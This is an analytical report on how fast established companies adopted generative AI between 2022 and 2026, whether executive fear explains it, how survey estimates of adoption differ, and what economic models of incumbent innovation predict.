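# Why established companies adopted generative AI quickly, and the role of pressure on their executives

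## What is claimed about established companies and generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content when a user types a request in ordinary language. Most of the generative AI that companies use runs on large language models. Developers train these programs on enormous quantities of text until they can plausibly continue almost any passage, then train them further to follow instructions. The technology reached the wider public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT.

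Established companies, or incumbents, are firms such as banks, insurers and car makers that had customers, staff and routines before generative AI arrived, unlike start-ups built around the technology. Business writers have long expected incumbents to be slow to adopt anything new. *Blind to Disruption* (Blank, 2025) tells the standard story through the American carriage makers of the 1890s. Most of them dismissed the first cars, reasonably enough, because the cars were loud, unreliable and expensive, and there were no petrol stations. Clayton Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* turned such cases into a general theory that incumbents ignore a new product for too long because it starts out worse than the one they sell.

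Many observers think generative AI broke this pattern. They say large companies adopted it unusually early because their executives feared either that the firm would fail without it or that they would lose their own jobs.

Saying that companies "took up" generative AI can mean two things, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them. Adoption means that a firm uses the technology in at least one part of its business, so a company can adopt quickly and change very little. Depth of use is how many of its workers use it, how often, and for how much of their work. According to figures for early 2026 quoted in *Tech is in turmoil—but the rest of corporate America isn’t* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 72% of enterprises had at least one AI system doing live work, while 38% of employees used generative AI daily.

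### From late 2022 to late 2026

Large companies hesitated at first. In 2023 Apple, Samsung and others barred staff from using ChatGPT for fear of leaks, and that August OpenAI released a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data (Fortune, 2023). In October about 100 chief executives met to discuss the technology (Fortune, 2023). Jennifer Tejada, who ran the software company PagerDuty and co-chaired the meeting, thought they were caught between FOMO, the fear of missing out, and "FOGI", the fear of getting in.

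By early 2025 the second fear had faded. Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which stores and manages documents for companies, had watched large customers resist cloud computing (renting storage and processing over the internet) years before. In *Aaron Levie, CEO of Box, on Box AI, Enterprise Enthusiasm*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he said the same kind of customer now wanted to use AI in more places than was practical, and that deployment at scale had barely started. In June 2025, *From Demos to Deals* (Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) described "CEO-led mandates" at many of the Fortune 500, the 500 American companies with the highest revenue. In November, Stefano Puntoni of the Wharton business school told Fortune (2025) that most enterprises had moved on from banning AI to working out how to use it within limits, and that learning to use it well would probably take a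 decade.

The product then changed with coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said these agents "basically didn't work before December" 2025 but had worked since. Companies' ability to keep pace was still a concern in November 2026. Estrada (2026), in *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?*, cited a McKinsey survey in which only about 37% of respondents reported that AI had contributed positively to earnings, and most of those reported a small contribution.

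### The claim in its parts

The strongest version of the claim is that, within about three years of ChatGPT's release, the largest and usually slowest companies were buying, building and deploying generative AI sooner than they had taken up earlier technologies. According to this claim, their leaders believed that if they waited, the company would fail and they would lose their jobs. So the leaders ordered the projects and had their own staff build the tools before customers had asked for them.

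That is five claims, and each can fail separately.

1. Companies moved fast. This needs a comparison: with the same companies' adoption of the cloud, say, or with what forecasters expected.
2. Leaders thought the firm's survival was at stake. A commentary in Fortune (2025) makes the case for such a belief: more than half of the Fortune 500 of 2000 no longer exist, and the blame lies with leaders who read the signals too slowly. The statistic proves less than that, because companies also disappear through mergers. "Survival" is a slippery word too. When Murray (2023) offered Walmart as an incumbent that had held its own against digital challengers, in an argument tied to Andrew McAfee's book on the subject, the reply was "Continuing to exist is a really low bar."
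3. Leaders thought their own jobs were at stake. Here the pressure runs in both directions. Seitz (2025), in *Optimistically Scared*, reports a day's discussion with twenty directors, vice-presidents and chief executives from firms such as Walmart and Accenture. They feared an accusation of falling behind, and they also feared that "a failed project could ruin my career".
4. Senior management started, approved or ordered the projects. The mandates that Tan and colleagues mention are of this kind.
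5. Companies built their own tools. Most of the Fortune 500 now use some AI agent of their own making, according to Fortune (2026). Against that, a16z found in 2025 that ready-made products were overtaking custom ones. The line between them is blurry anyway, since an internal tool usually sits on top of another firm's model.

The claim that pressure on executives caused established companies to adopt generative AI quickly needs its own test. A chief executive may be sincerely frightened, and the company may still have moved quickly for another reason.

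### Who makes the argument, and what they sell

The best-known advocate of the claim that established companies are adopting generative AI quickly is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that big financial and pharmaceutical companies were adopting Claude Code "much faster than enterprises typically adopt new technology", and that many enterprises were taking shortcuts through their usual purchasing procedures. He also said that adoption still takes time because lawyers and security staff must approve the product, and leaders must justify spending perhaps $50 million on it and then explain the plan to people two levels down. Anthropic earns its money from these contracts, and investors who expect fast adoption will value the company more highly.

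Kimberly Tan (2026), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports in *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI* that 29% of the Fortune 500 were live, paying customers of a leading AI start-up a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. Start-ups used to sell to other start-ups for years before a customer of that size would sign, and Tan writes that AI "has upended that norm". Her firm invests in AI start-ups and profits if large companies look like willing buyers. Some of the data are private figures that start-ups chose to share. Tan counted a company only if it had signed a top-down contract, so the 29% cannot be evidence that adoption came from the top.

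In SaaStr's *The New Rules of AI Investing*, Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, says companies are adopting generative AI faster than any other technology in his three decades in the industry. He says large companies are leading as much as young digital ones. Google Cloud sells computing and AI models to these companies.

May Habib, co-founder and chief executive of Writer, which sells AI agents to large companies, has described Fortune 500 executives as having a "collective panic attack", according to Lichtenberg. In *The AI leadership reckoning is here*, Habib (2026) links record turnover among top executives in 2025 to AI spending that had changed nothing, and calls this a "sink-or-swim moment" for leaders. She offers no evidence there that AI caused the turnover. HumanX's *May Habib*, a conference biography, lists Accenture, Uber and Vanguard among Writer's customers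 and a talk on "AI-first or AI-dead" companies. VentureBeat reports that she told the audience at another conference that leaders go wrong by delegating AI to their IT departments. An executive who accepts all this has a strong reason to take charge of AI personally and to buy a platform like Writer's.

None of these four makes the whole argument. Amodei, Tan and deSouza say that established companies adopted generative AI quickly, but they mostly credit the product. Habib describes the fear among executives, but she thinks most of the companies have little to show for adopting the technology. The strong claim, that fear caused the fast adoption, combines the first three accounts with Habib's, and the link between them is its weakest point.

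### The view that companies are too slow

Many informed people think established companies have been slow to adopt AI. Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors and advises boards on AI, makes this case in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), published under Lichtenberg's byline. He argues that companies lag because skilled people are scarce and managers are cautious or protecting themselves, and he warns that their competitors won't wait. He also thinks career concerns affect adoption, but he says they slow it down.

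In McKinsey's *Elad Gil on the future of AI*, the investor Elad Gil says that AI will spread in the same way as the internet, mobile phones and the cloud, which Silicon Valley start-ups adopted early and which each took about ten more years to spread elsewhere. Levie, who had talked of enthusiasm in 2025, was stressing by April 2026 that a regional bank or an old manufacturer is very different from a software firm, with scattered data, ageing systems and less technical staff. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that chief executives often understand the potential well but that a company of 10,000 or 100,000 people takes time to change.

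The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Those who call adoption fast are usually comparing it with earlier technologies, while those who call it slow are comparing it with what the models can already do, or with start-ups. Sellers can use either claim to win an order, by telling a customer that everyone else is moving quickly or that the customer is moving too slowly. Bret Taylor, who runs the AI-agent company Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board, presents slowness as a threat to established companies. In Ramp's *Bret Taylor*, he sees an opening for "insurgents to become incumbents".

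### Explanations that do not need fear

Generative AI was easy to access. Karpathy pointed out in *Power to the people* (2025) that earlier technologies usually spread from governments to corporations to individuals, while language models spread in the opposite direction. They were cheap or free, and anyone with a web browser could use them. Karpathy saw this as a reason why individuals gained more than corporations, which still had to deal with legacy systems, legal risk and bureaucracy. But easy access also meant that a firm could adopt generative AI, in a minimal sense, without installing anything.

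Employees may have started using generative AI before their companies bought it. Nick Smith, founder of the sales software company Sailes, told The Information that AI initiatives mostly began with lower-level employees who adopted the tools early and without company approval. Staff use of AI tools that their employer hasn't supplied or approved is usually called shadow AI.

The models also improved quickly at particular tasks, and Tan's explanation relies heavily on this. Companies bought AI mainly for writing code, where anyone can run the result and see whether it works, and for customer support, where agents follow written procedures and can pass hard cases to a human. Amodei's comparison is probably the most telling. Enterprises adopted Claude Code much faster than they had adopted Anthropic's API, which lets a customer's own programs call the model, when the API was all Anthropic sold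 them. The seller and the type of buyer were the same, but the product was better. Executives may have grown more anxious in the meantime, which weakens the comparison, but fear alone would not explain why companies adopted one product faster than the other.

Suppliers added AI to software that firms already paid for. Box, for example, connected models to the documents that its roughly 115,000 customer companies stored with it, under the existing permissions. These customers did not need to choose a new supplier or move any data.

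Ordinary profit is another explanation, and it doesn't depend on executives being frightened. SaaStr argues that cautious enterprises moved early because AI could cut labour costs measurably within months. Hospitals, which had been slow to buy earlier software, paid tens of millions of dollars for tools that take notes for doctors.

### What would tell the explanations apart

These claims could all be partly true, and all are consistent with rising adoption. They differ on which companies adopt first, when they adopt, and what happens afterwards.

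| Explanation | What should be visible if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival stakes | Firms with the most dangerous rivals move first; news of a competitor's adoption speeds a firm up | Sheltered firms move just as early |
| Career stakes | Speed varies with how secure the chief executive is; announcements and usage targets run ahead of useful work | Owner-managers with no board to please behave the same way |
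| Easy access | Individuals and small firms adopt as readily as large ones; use stalls where a tool needs company data | Large firms lead even where the tool is hard to install |
| Employees first | Staff use personal accounts before the company signs anything | Use begins only after the official launch |
| Better models | Adoption jumps after model releases and clusters in tasks that models do well | Firms spread spending evenly over tasks, good and bad |
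| Bundling | Adoption follows the software a firm already had, and many licences sit idle | Firms switch supplier to get AI |
| Labour savings | Firms with large wage bills in suitable tasks go first, and cancel if savings fail to appear | Spending grows for years without returns |

Executives who fear for their company's survival should care how deeply staff use AI, because only results will help, while those who fear that the board will remove them may be satisfied with visible activity. Levie heard from an employee of one large company that it measured staff on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they used, and that people were setting agents to "useless tasks" to reach their numbers. Executives' fear for their own jobs would produce this behavior, though this is one second-hand story about an unnamed company.

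Several kinds of evidence about why companies adopted AI are weak. An order from the top fits the fear explanation, but a chief executive might also issue one to bring shadow AI under control or because they expect savings. Whether staff began using AI heavily before or after the order matters more than the order itself. Tools built in-house are also weak evidence, since a company that worries about leaks has a reason to build them whether or not it feels threatened. Early adoption by software companies fits two explanations equally well: better models, because coding is what the models do best, and survival stakes, because AI threatens software companies directly. A threatened industry whose work suits the models badly would be a better test.

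Surveys of executives help only a little in choosing between explanations. In IBM's *Enterprise generative AI*, chief executives report pressure to speed up from investors and, in over half of cases, from employees too, so the survey supports two rival explanations. The study behind Computer Weekly's *Kearney Futurum big enterprise CEOs make AI core to future* is more useful. Only about a quarter of the chief executives cited explicit requests from clients, while over half felt an internal imperative to prepare for disruption. They were moving ahead of demand, as the survival explanation predicts. But a calm executive who expected demand to arrive soon would do the same. Telling the two apart would require a case where a firm's beliefs about its rivals changed while the product and its price stayed the same.

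## How quickly companies adopted it, compared with forecasts and earlier technologies

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that published estimates of the share of businesses using AI differ by more than a factor of ten. The US Census Bureau put it at 5% of American firms in early 2024, while McKinsey put it at 88% of organisations in 2025. Growth accounts for some of the gap, but most of it comes from what the researchers asked, whom they asked and how they added up the answers. Established companies can therefore appear to have adopted AI quickly or slowly, depending on the survey.

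Nearly all of these estimates cover AI of every kind, including the machine-learning systems that some banks used to catch fraud before ChatGPT existed. A rise in the total therefore doesn't always mean that use of generative AI rose.

### What each survey counted

The Census Bureau has asked American businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each round, it contacts 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so it surveys each business every twelve weeks. About 20,000 replied per round at the end of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve research note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to use AI within the next six months.

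According to the summary in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. But the question in those years covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker whose office wrote its adverts with ChatGPT should have answered no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to AI used "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3%, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. Among five industries that Allen compared, the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services such as law and consulting. Manufacturers were probably using AI mostly for office work, which the old question didn't cover.

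On the new question, the rate hovered between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate had risen to 24.6% by the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultancy Kent Applied reprints the Bureau's results.

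That is the last reading with comparable wording. From 19 October, because of a presidential executive order, the Bureau had to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. The share answering "do not know" rose from 10–11% at the end of 2025 to 13.9% (International Business Times UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026). Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

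The Bureau also ran a longer supplement of AI questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used it. Most adopters (57%) used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing.

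In the same months, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same set of questions. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University ran the national surveys. In the American and British surveys, staff recruit executives by telephone, check who they are and don't pay them, because paid online surveys attract impostors. The executves saw a list of technologies (text generation with language models, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and so on) and ticked the ones their firm was using. On average, 69% of firms used at least one, with 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Text generation was the most common use, at 41% of firms. When the British survey asked the same question in early 2025, about nine months before, the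 share using at least one was 61%.

Larger, more productive and better-paying British firms were more likely to use AI, while older firms and firms with older directors were less likely to. When all these traits were included in one regression, the most robust predictors were productivity, number of employees, pay and the age of the directors, but not the age of the firm. This suggests that older directors, rather than the firm's own age, may slow adoption.

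The executives also reported using AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Of these executives, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. In Britain the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. Such limited use is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company's survival depends on AI, although executives can believe in a technology, such as industrial robots, without using it themselves.

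In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of American adults that Allen also uses, 41% of the workforce reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. In the same survey, 12% had used it daily in the previous week. That is less than a third of the 38% that Lichtenberg quoted for early 2026, and a few months of growth cannot plausibly explain the difference.

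Payment records provide a check on adoption that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Its data cover only customers of Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for other firms, and those customers may not be representative of American businesses as a whole.

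| Measure | Who supplies the answer | Period | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census survey, old question | Businesses of all sizes | September 2025 | About 10% of firms |
| Census survey, new question, from Kent Applied | Businesses of all sizes | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% of firms |
| Census supplement, from Bonney and colleagues | Businesses of all sizes | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% of firms; 32% employment-weighted |
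| Four-country survey, from Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of firms |
| American part of that survey, from Allen | Senior executives | November 2025 | 78% employment-weighted; 54% for language models |
| Real-Time Population Survey, from Allen | Individual workers | November 2025 | 41% of workers, generative AI only |
| Payment records, from the FRED Blog | Ramp's customers | September 2026 | More than half of businesses |

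### Why the figures are so far apart

Some of the gap comes from how the rates are calculated. A firm rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers, so it measures the share of workers whose employer has adopted the technology.

Suppose there are 100 firms. Ninety have five workers each, and 18 of those firms use AI. The other ten have 500 workers each, and four of those firms use AI. The share of firms using AI is then 22%. Those firms employ 2,090 of the 5,450 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 38%. If one of the four large adopters stopped using AI, the firm rate would fall by one percentage point and the employment-weighted rate by nine.

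By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of American firms and employ about 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. The unweighted adoption rate therefore mostly reflects very small businesses and is a poor guide to how quickly established companies adopted the technology. The rate weighted by employment mostly reflects big employers, but it counts a firm with 500 workers in full even if only three people in marketing use the technology.

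Yotzov and colleagues report from a survey of executives that 78% of firms in the United States use AI. Allen, using the same survey, describes the 78% as employment-weighted, which would make it the share of workers at adopting firms. It is therefore not directly comparable with the Census Bureau's 18%, which is a share of firms.

Allen thought differences in sampling and in the unit counted were probably the largest cause of the gap. The Census supplement allows a rough test of this, because Bonney and colleagues calculated an employment-weighted rate of 32% for almost the same months. Weighting by employment therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, but not for the other 46.

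Question wording probably explains much of the difference between the survey estimates. An executive given a list of uses may tick "visual content creation" because the marketing team made some pictures last spring, while the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks. The Bureau also designed its original question to capture only significant uses, and Allen thinks respondents may still read the new one that way.

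The surveys also differ in who answered them. About one in ten Census respondents did not know whether their business used AI. The executives presumably knew more, but they may also have wanted to look up to date. Allen raises this possibility and notes that the direction of the bias has probably reversed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, managers had a reason to keep quiet about AI use, but by 2025 senior leaders faced pressure to report it. This makes the career-stakes explanation harder to test, because executives who feel judged on AI may overstate their firms' adoption, and the inflated figures would look like proof that pressure sped it up. The bias is probably not very large in the executive survey, because people trying to impress would be unlikely to admit that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity, as nine in ten of those executives did.

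Workers' answers suggest that the Census figures are too low for generative AI. If 41% of workers used it on the job, and firms reporting any AI use employed only 32%, then at least 9% of workers used it at firms that did not report it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows a similar gap. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had staff using AI without counting themselves as users. Some of that is employees using AI without their employer's approval, and some is probably small-business owners who don't count minor uses such as drafting an email. For the end of 2025, the executives' figure of 54% of workers at firms using language models looks more believable than either 18% or 78%.

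### Companies' own forecasts

Whether companies adopted generative AI faster than expected depends on whose forecast is used. Companies' own forecasts are the best documented, because businesses that answer the Census survey also report whether they expect to use AI within six months. Readers can compare the share that expected to use AI with the share that used it six months later.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares American businesses' adoption of AI with their own forecasts from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their expectations. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. So in the year after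 ChatGPT's release, when excitement was high and many large companies were banning it, American businesses as a whole adopted AI more slowly than they had expected.

The forecasts then improved. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that adoption by the end of June was in line with that. Goldschlag noticed that the forecasts had also predicted that adoption would speed up. Expected use started climbing in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025, when it began to climb faster.

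The last readings on the old survey question were about 10% for use and 14% for planned use, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), which describes the charts in Allen's note. The question changed in November 2025, so nobody can now check whether use among those firms reached 14%.

Businesses that answered the supplement expected the rate under the new question to reach 22% within six months. Kent Applied reprints fortnightly results in which the rate ranged from 20.6% to 21.8% between mid-May and late July 2026, six months after the supplement's surveys. This is slightly below the forecast, but the difference may be survey noise.

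Later in 2026, companies seem to have exceeded their own forecasts of AI use. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, expected use never exceeded 23% in any survey up to early May 2026. In September and early October, six months after the surveys of March and early April, actual use was between 23.8% and 24.6%. That is a real but modest acceleration of at least 0.8 points above forecast, and more if the forecasts from those months were below the 23% maximum. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services had already exceeded their late-2025 forecasts by the second quarter of 2026. This matters because banks and insurers are typical established companies, though Goldschlag puts the standard error of an industry's rate at one to three points, so small differences from forecast at that level are within the margin of error.

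The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that the forecasts came within two percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries. An error of two points is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but it would have been about half the total in late 2023, when fewer than one in twenty did.

This comparison has limits. The forecasts look only six months ahead, and a firm that adopts faster than it expected will raise its next forecast, so the gap between forecast and actual adoption can stay small even while adoption runs far ahead of what anyone imagined in 2022. The totals can also match when individual forecasts are wrong, if some firms that planned to adopt didn't and others adopted without planning to. And most of the forecasts come from very small firms, since 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

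Executives at larger companies may be worse at forecasting AI adoption. In the four-country survey, 69% said their firms already used AI, and 75% expected them to use it within the next three years. That implies a rise of six percentage points in three years, although adoption among British firms had just risen ten points in nine months. Many of the remaining firms may have little use for AI, but the forecast still looks low.

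### The dip in the summer of 2025

Large companies seemed to be giving up on AI for a few weeks in 2025. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported that the share of firms with more than 250 employees using AI peaked at just under 14% and fell to 12% over the summer. The investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the decline that September, and some people wondered whether AI had peaked.

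The fall may have been partly noise. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied about 2% of the Census replies in late 2025, or some 440 firms per survey. At that sample size, a rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, even before allowing for the survey's weights. But averaging several surveys reduces the error, so a real pause is also possible. Allen found that growth across all firms slowed in the second quarter of 2025 as well.

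The earlier pattern did not last. When Willison redrew the chart in November 2026, adoption among large firms, as measured by the broader question, had risen from about 30% in February to about 41% in October. He did not connect this line to the one for the earlier question because the wording had changed.

The dip is hard to explain if orders from the top drove adoption, because it came just when Tan and colleagues were describing mandates from chief executives at many of the Fortune 500. Mandates may mostly put chatbots into offices, and the survey question at that time excluded office work. They may also take a while to change what people do. The recovery began after coding agents started working well, which fits the explanation that better models drove adoption at least as well as it fits the one about mandates.

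### What outside forecasters expected

Outside forecasters mostly underestimated progress in AI, though they were not predicting companies' use of it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to eighteen.

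Forecasts of the AI suppliers' revenue are more directly relevant to company adoption, and those for 2026 were already high. According to Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025 and was aiming for $30 billion in 2026. Lee gave an 80% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would meet their goals for the year. An outsider who expected OpenAI's revenue to double would not have been surprised by companies buying quickly.

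Revenue is an imperfect measure of how quickly established companies adopted generative AI, because it includes subscriptions paid by individuals and spending by start-ups. It also reflects how much companies use the technology more than whether they have adopted it. A bank counts once in an adoption survey whether it has ten users or ten thousand, but its bill rises with the number of users.

Predictions about company budgets were more pessimistic. In October 2025 the research firm Forrester (2025) predicted that enterprises would put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027, because fewer than a third of decision-makers could link AI to their company's financial growth. The share of firms using AI kept rising through 2026, but that doesn't rule out a delay in spending, since a firm can go on using AI while it postpones new spending.

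In Todd's results, the people with the most to gain from optimism about AI were also the best at forecasting it, so sellers' interest in AI's success is not enough reason to dismiss what they report about their customers. However, forecasting what a model will do is a different skill from knowing why a bank bought it.

Most of these forecasters underestimated the technology, which weakens the argument that fear drove adoption. If the models turned out better than almost everyone expected, companies had a reason to buy more than expected without feeling threatened. Unexpectedly high spending could be evidence of panic only if it exceeded what the improvement in the models would justify.

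### Earlier technologies

Few American firms used AI before ChatGPT. Yotzov and colleagues report estimates from the 2019 Annual Business Survey, a large government survey, that 3% of firms, employing 13% of workers, used it. The first figure from the Census Bureau's newer survey, in September 2023, was 3.7%. The two surveys asked different questions, but together they suggest that adoption hardly changed in about five years. Use then almost tripled in two years, as measured by the same question in the newer survey. Adoption sped up around the arrival of chatbots, as it had not with earlier kinds of AI.

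The contrast with older machinery is even greater, as cases collected by Goldschlag show. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. Electricity rose from 9% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1909 to 53% in 1929. The first industrial robot was installed in 1961, and sixty years later 12% of manufacturing establishments had one.

The personal computer is a fairer comparison, because it also spread through offices. In 1984, 24.6% of employed American adults used a computer at work, and by 1997 the share was 49.8%, an increase of about two percentage points a year. At that pace, computers would have reached 41% of workers in about 1992, 11 years after IBM's first personal computer went on sale. Generative AI reached the same share three years after ChatGPT appeared, and its use at work rose almost ten points in the year to November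 2025.

This is the best evidence of unusually fast adoption, but it has two weaknesses. First, a computer in 1984 was expensive, took up a desk and required training, while a chatbot ran on the computer and internet connection that the worker already had. Second, Goldschlag notes that digital products can spread very quickly when people only need to sign up. For example, the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% in five years. By comparison, generative AI spread quickly but not exceptionally so.

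The comparison's other weakness is that the figures measure different things. The electricity series gives the share of factory power that came from electric motors, while the AI figures mostly record whether anyone used AI at all. The share of working time that involves AI would be a closer match, though still a rough one, because an hour spent with AI may produce more than an ordinary hour. American employees reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week in December 2025, according to Yotzov and colleagues, which is between 4% and 5% of a forty-hour week. By that measure, AI at the end of 2025 was less far along than electricity in 1909.

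Measured adoption speed also depends on the starting date. The figure of forty-five years for electric motors counts from the first factory that installed one. Counting AI the same way would mean starting from the first company that ran a machine-learning system, decades before ChatGPT. Most claims of record speed count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but count earlier technologies from when they first left the laboratory.

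The comparison with the internet and cloud computing, the technologies sellers mention most often, rests mainly on recollection. Elad Gil estimated that each took about ten more years to spread beyond Silicon Valley, and deSouza and Levie remember large customers buying the cloud much more slowly than AI. They were there and may well be right, but the share of firms with 250 or more employees using AI four years after ChatGPT, 41%, would be consistent with either a ten-year spread or a faster one.

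### Whose expectations companies beat

AI progressed faster than superforecasters expected, and generative AI reached workers several times faster than computers did. Companies adopted AI more slowly than they had planned in 2023, were roughly on schedule in 2025 and early 2026, and were about a percentage point or more ahead by autumn. Their plans are more useful than forecasts or earlier technologies for judging whether fear drove adoption. If fear had made companies drop everything to adopt AI, they should have exceeded the plans they gave the Census Bureau six months earlier, and American companies mostly have not. Fear could still have shaped those plans, and the official figures group firms with 250 employees with Walmart, so they cannot rule out that a few hundred of the largest companies moved very differently from the rest.

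## Why a threatened company or manager may adopt early: the economic models

Economists have modeled how the threat of competition can affect a company's plans to adopt a technology. In these models, the company decides rationally, by comparing what it would earn if it adopted the technology with what it would earn if it didn't. A threat speeds up adoption because it lowers what the company would earn without the technology.

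### Why an established company should be slow

If a company with a market to itself earns 10 a year and a new technology would let it earn 12, the company gains only 2 a year by adopting, because the new profit replaces the old. A newcomer that earned nothing before and could capture the same market with the same technology would gain all 12.

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less incentive to invent than a competitive firm, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Economists now call this the replacement effect. A law firm that bills by the hour has the same problem with AI, since a tool that halves the hours also halves the bill.

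Arrow also proved that a monopolist's incentive to innovate, as a share of an outside inventor's, always rises with the size of the improvement. Suppose customers buy 12 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 8 to make. A monopolist charges 10, sells 2 units and earns 4. If an invention cuts the cost to 6, the monopolist charges 9, sells 3 units and earns 9, a gain of 5. In a competitive industry the price would already be 8, and an outside inventor could charge producers a royalty of 2 on each of the 4 units they sell, earning 8. If the invention instead cuts the cost to 2, the monopolist gains 21 and the outside inventor earns 25. The monopolist's incentive is therefore about 63% of the outsider's for the small improvement and 84% for the large one. If generative AI is a big improvement, existing profits are a weaker reason for delay than they would be with a minor upgrade.

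Arrow's result assumes that nobody else can enter the monopolist's market, but few large companies today are safe from newcomers. He considered a company with a temporary lead that innovative newcomers could challenge to be closer to a competitive firm than to a monopolist. His proof also covers only inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce.

*Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the incentive to introduce a new product can be stronger for a monopolist than for a competing firm. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that this is because a company that owns both the old and new products can sell the old one to customers who won't pay much and the new one to those who will.

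### What a threat changes

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped Arrow's assumption that the monopolist is protected from new competitors. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a single patent on the new technology, and whoever spends more wins it.

The company that earns 10 today would earn 12 with the new technology. If the newcomer wins the patent, the two firms share the market, with the incumbent earning 3 and the newcomer 6. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 12 − 3 = 9 for the patent, while the newcomer would pay no more than 6. The incumbent wins because one seller can make more profit from the market (12) than two competing sellers can together (3 + 6 = 9). Of the 9 the incumbent would pay, 2 is the gain over its current profit and 7 is the loss it avoids.

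The incumbent would outbid the newcomer even for a technology it had no use for, since keeping the newcomer out is worth 7 to the incumbent and getting in is worth 6 to the newcomer. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) point out that the incumbent may then shelve the patent, neither using it nor licensing it. Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. Ceccagnoli found that incumbents with more market power or facing a threat of entry gain the most from patenting substitutes for their own technology before competitors can.

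Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that spending the most on research makes a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In her model, which includes this uncertainty, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

A simplified version of the example shows why. Let q be the probability that the newcomer will bring in the technology if the incumbent does nothing. The incumbent earns 12 if it moves first and expects to earn 10 − 7q if it doesn't, so moving first gains it 2 + 7q. The newcomer gains 6 by moving first, so the incumbent has the stronger incentive only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the incumbent's managers put q at 10%, they gain only 2.7 by moving first and will probably take their time. The incumbent's incentive therefore depends as much on how likely its managers think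 an attack is as on how much damage it would do.

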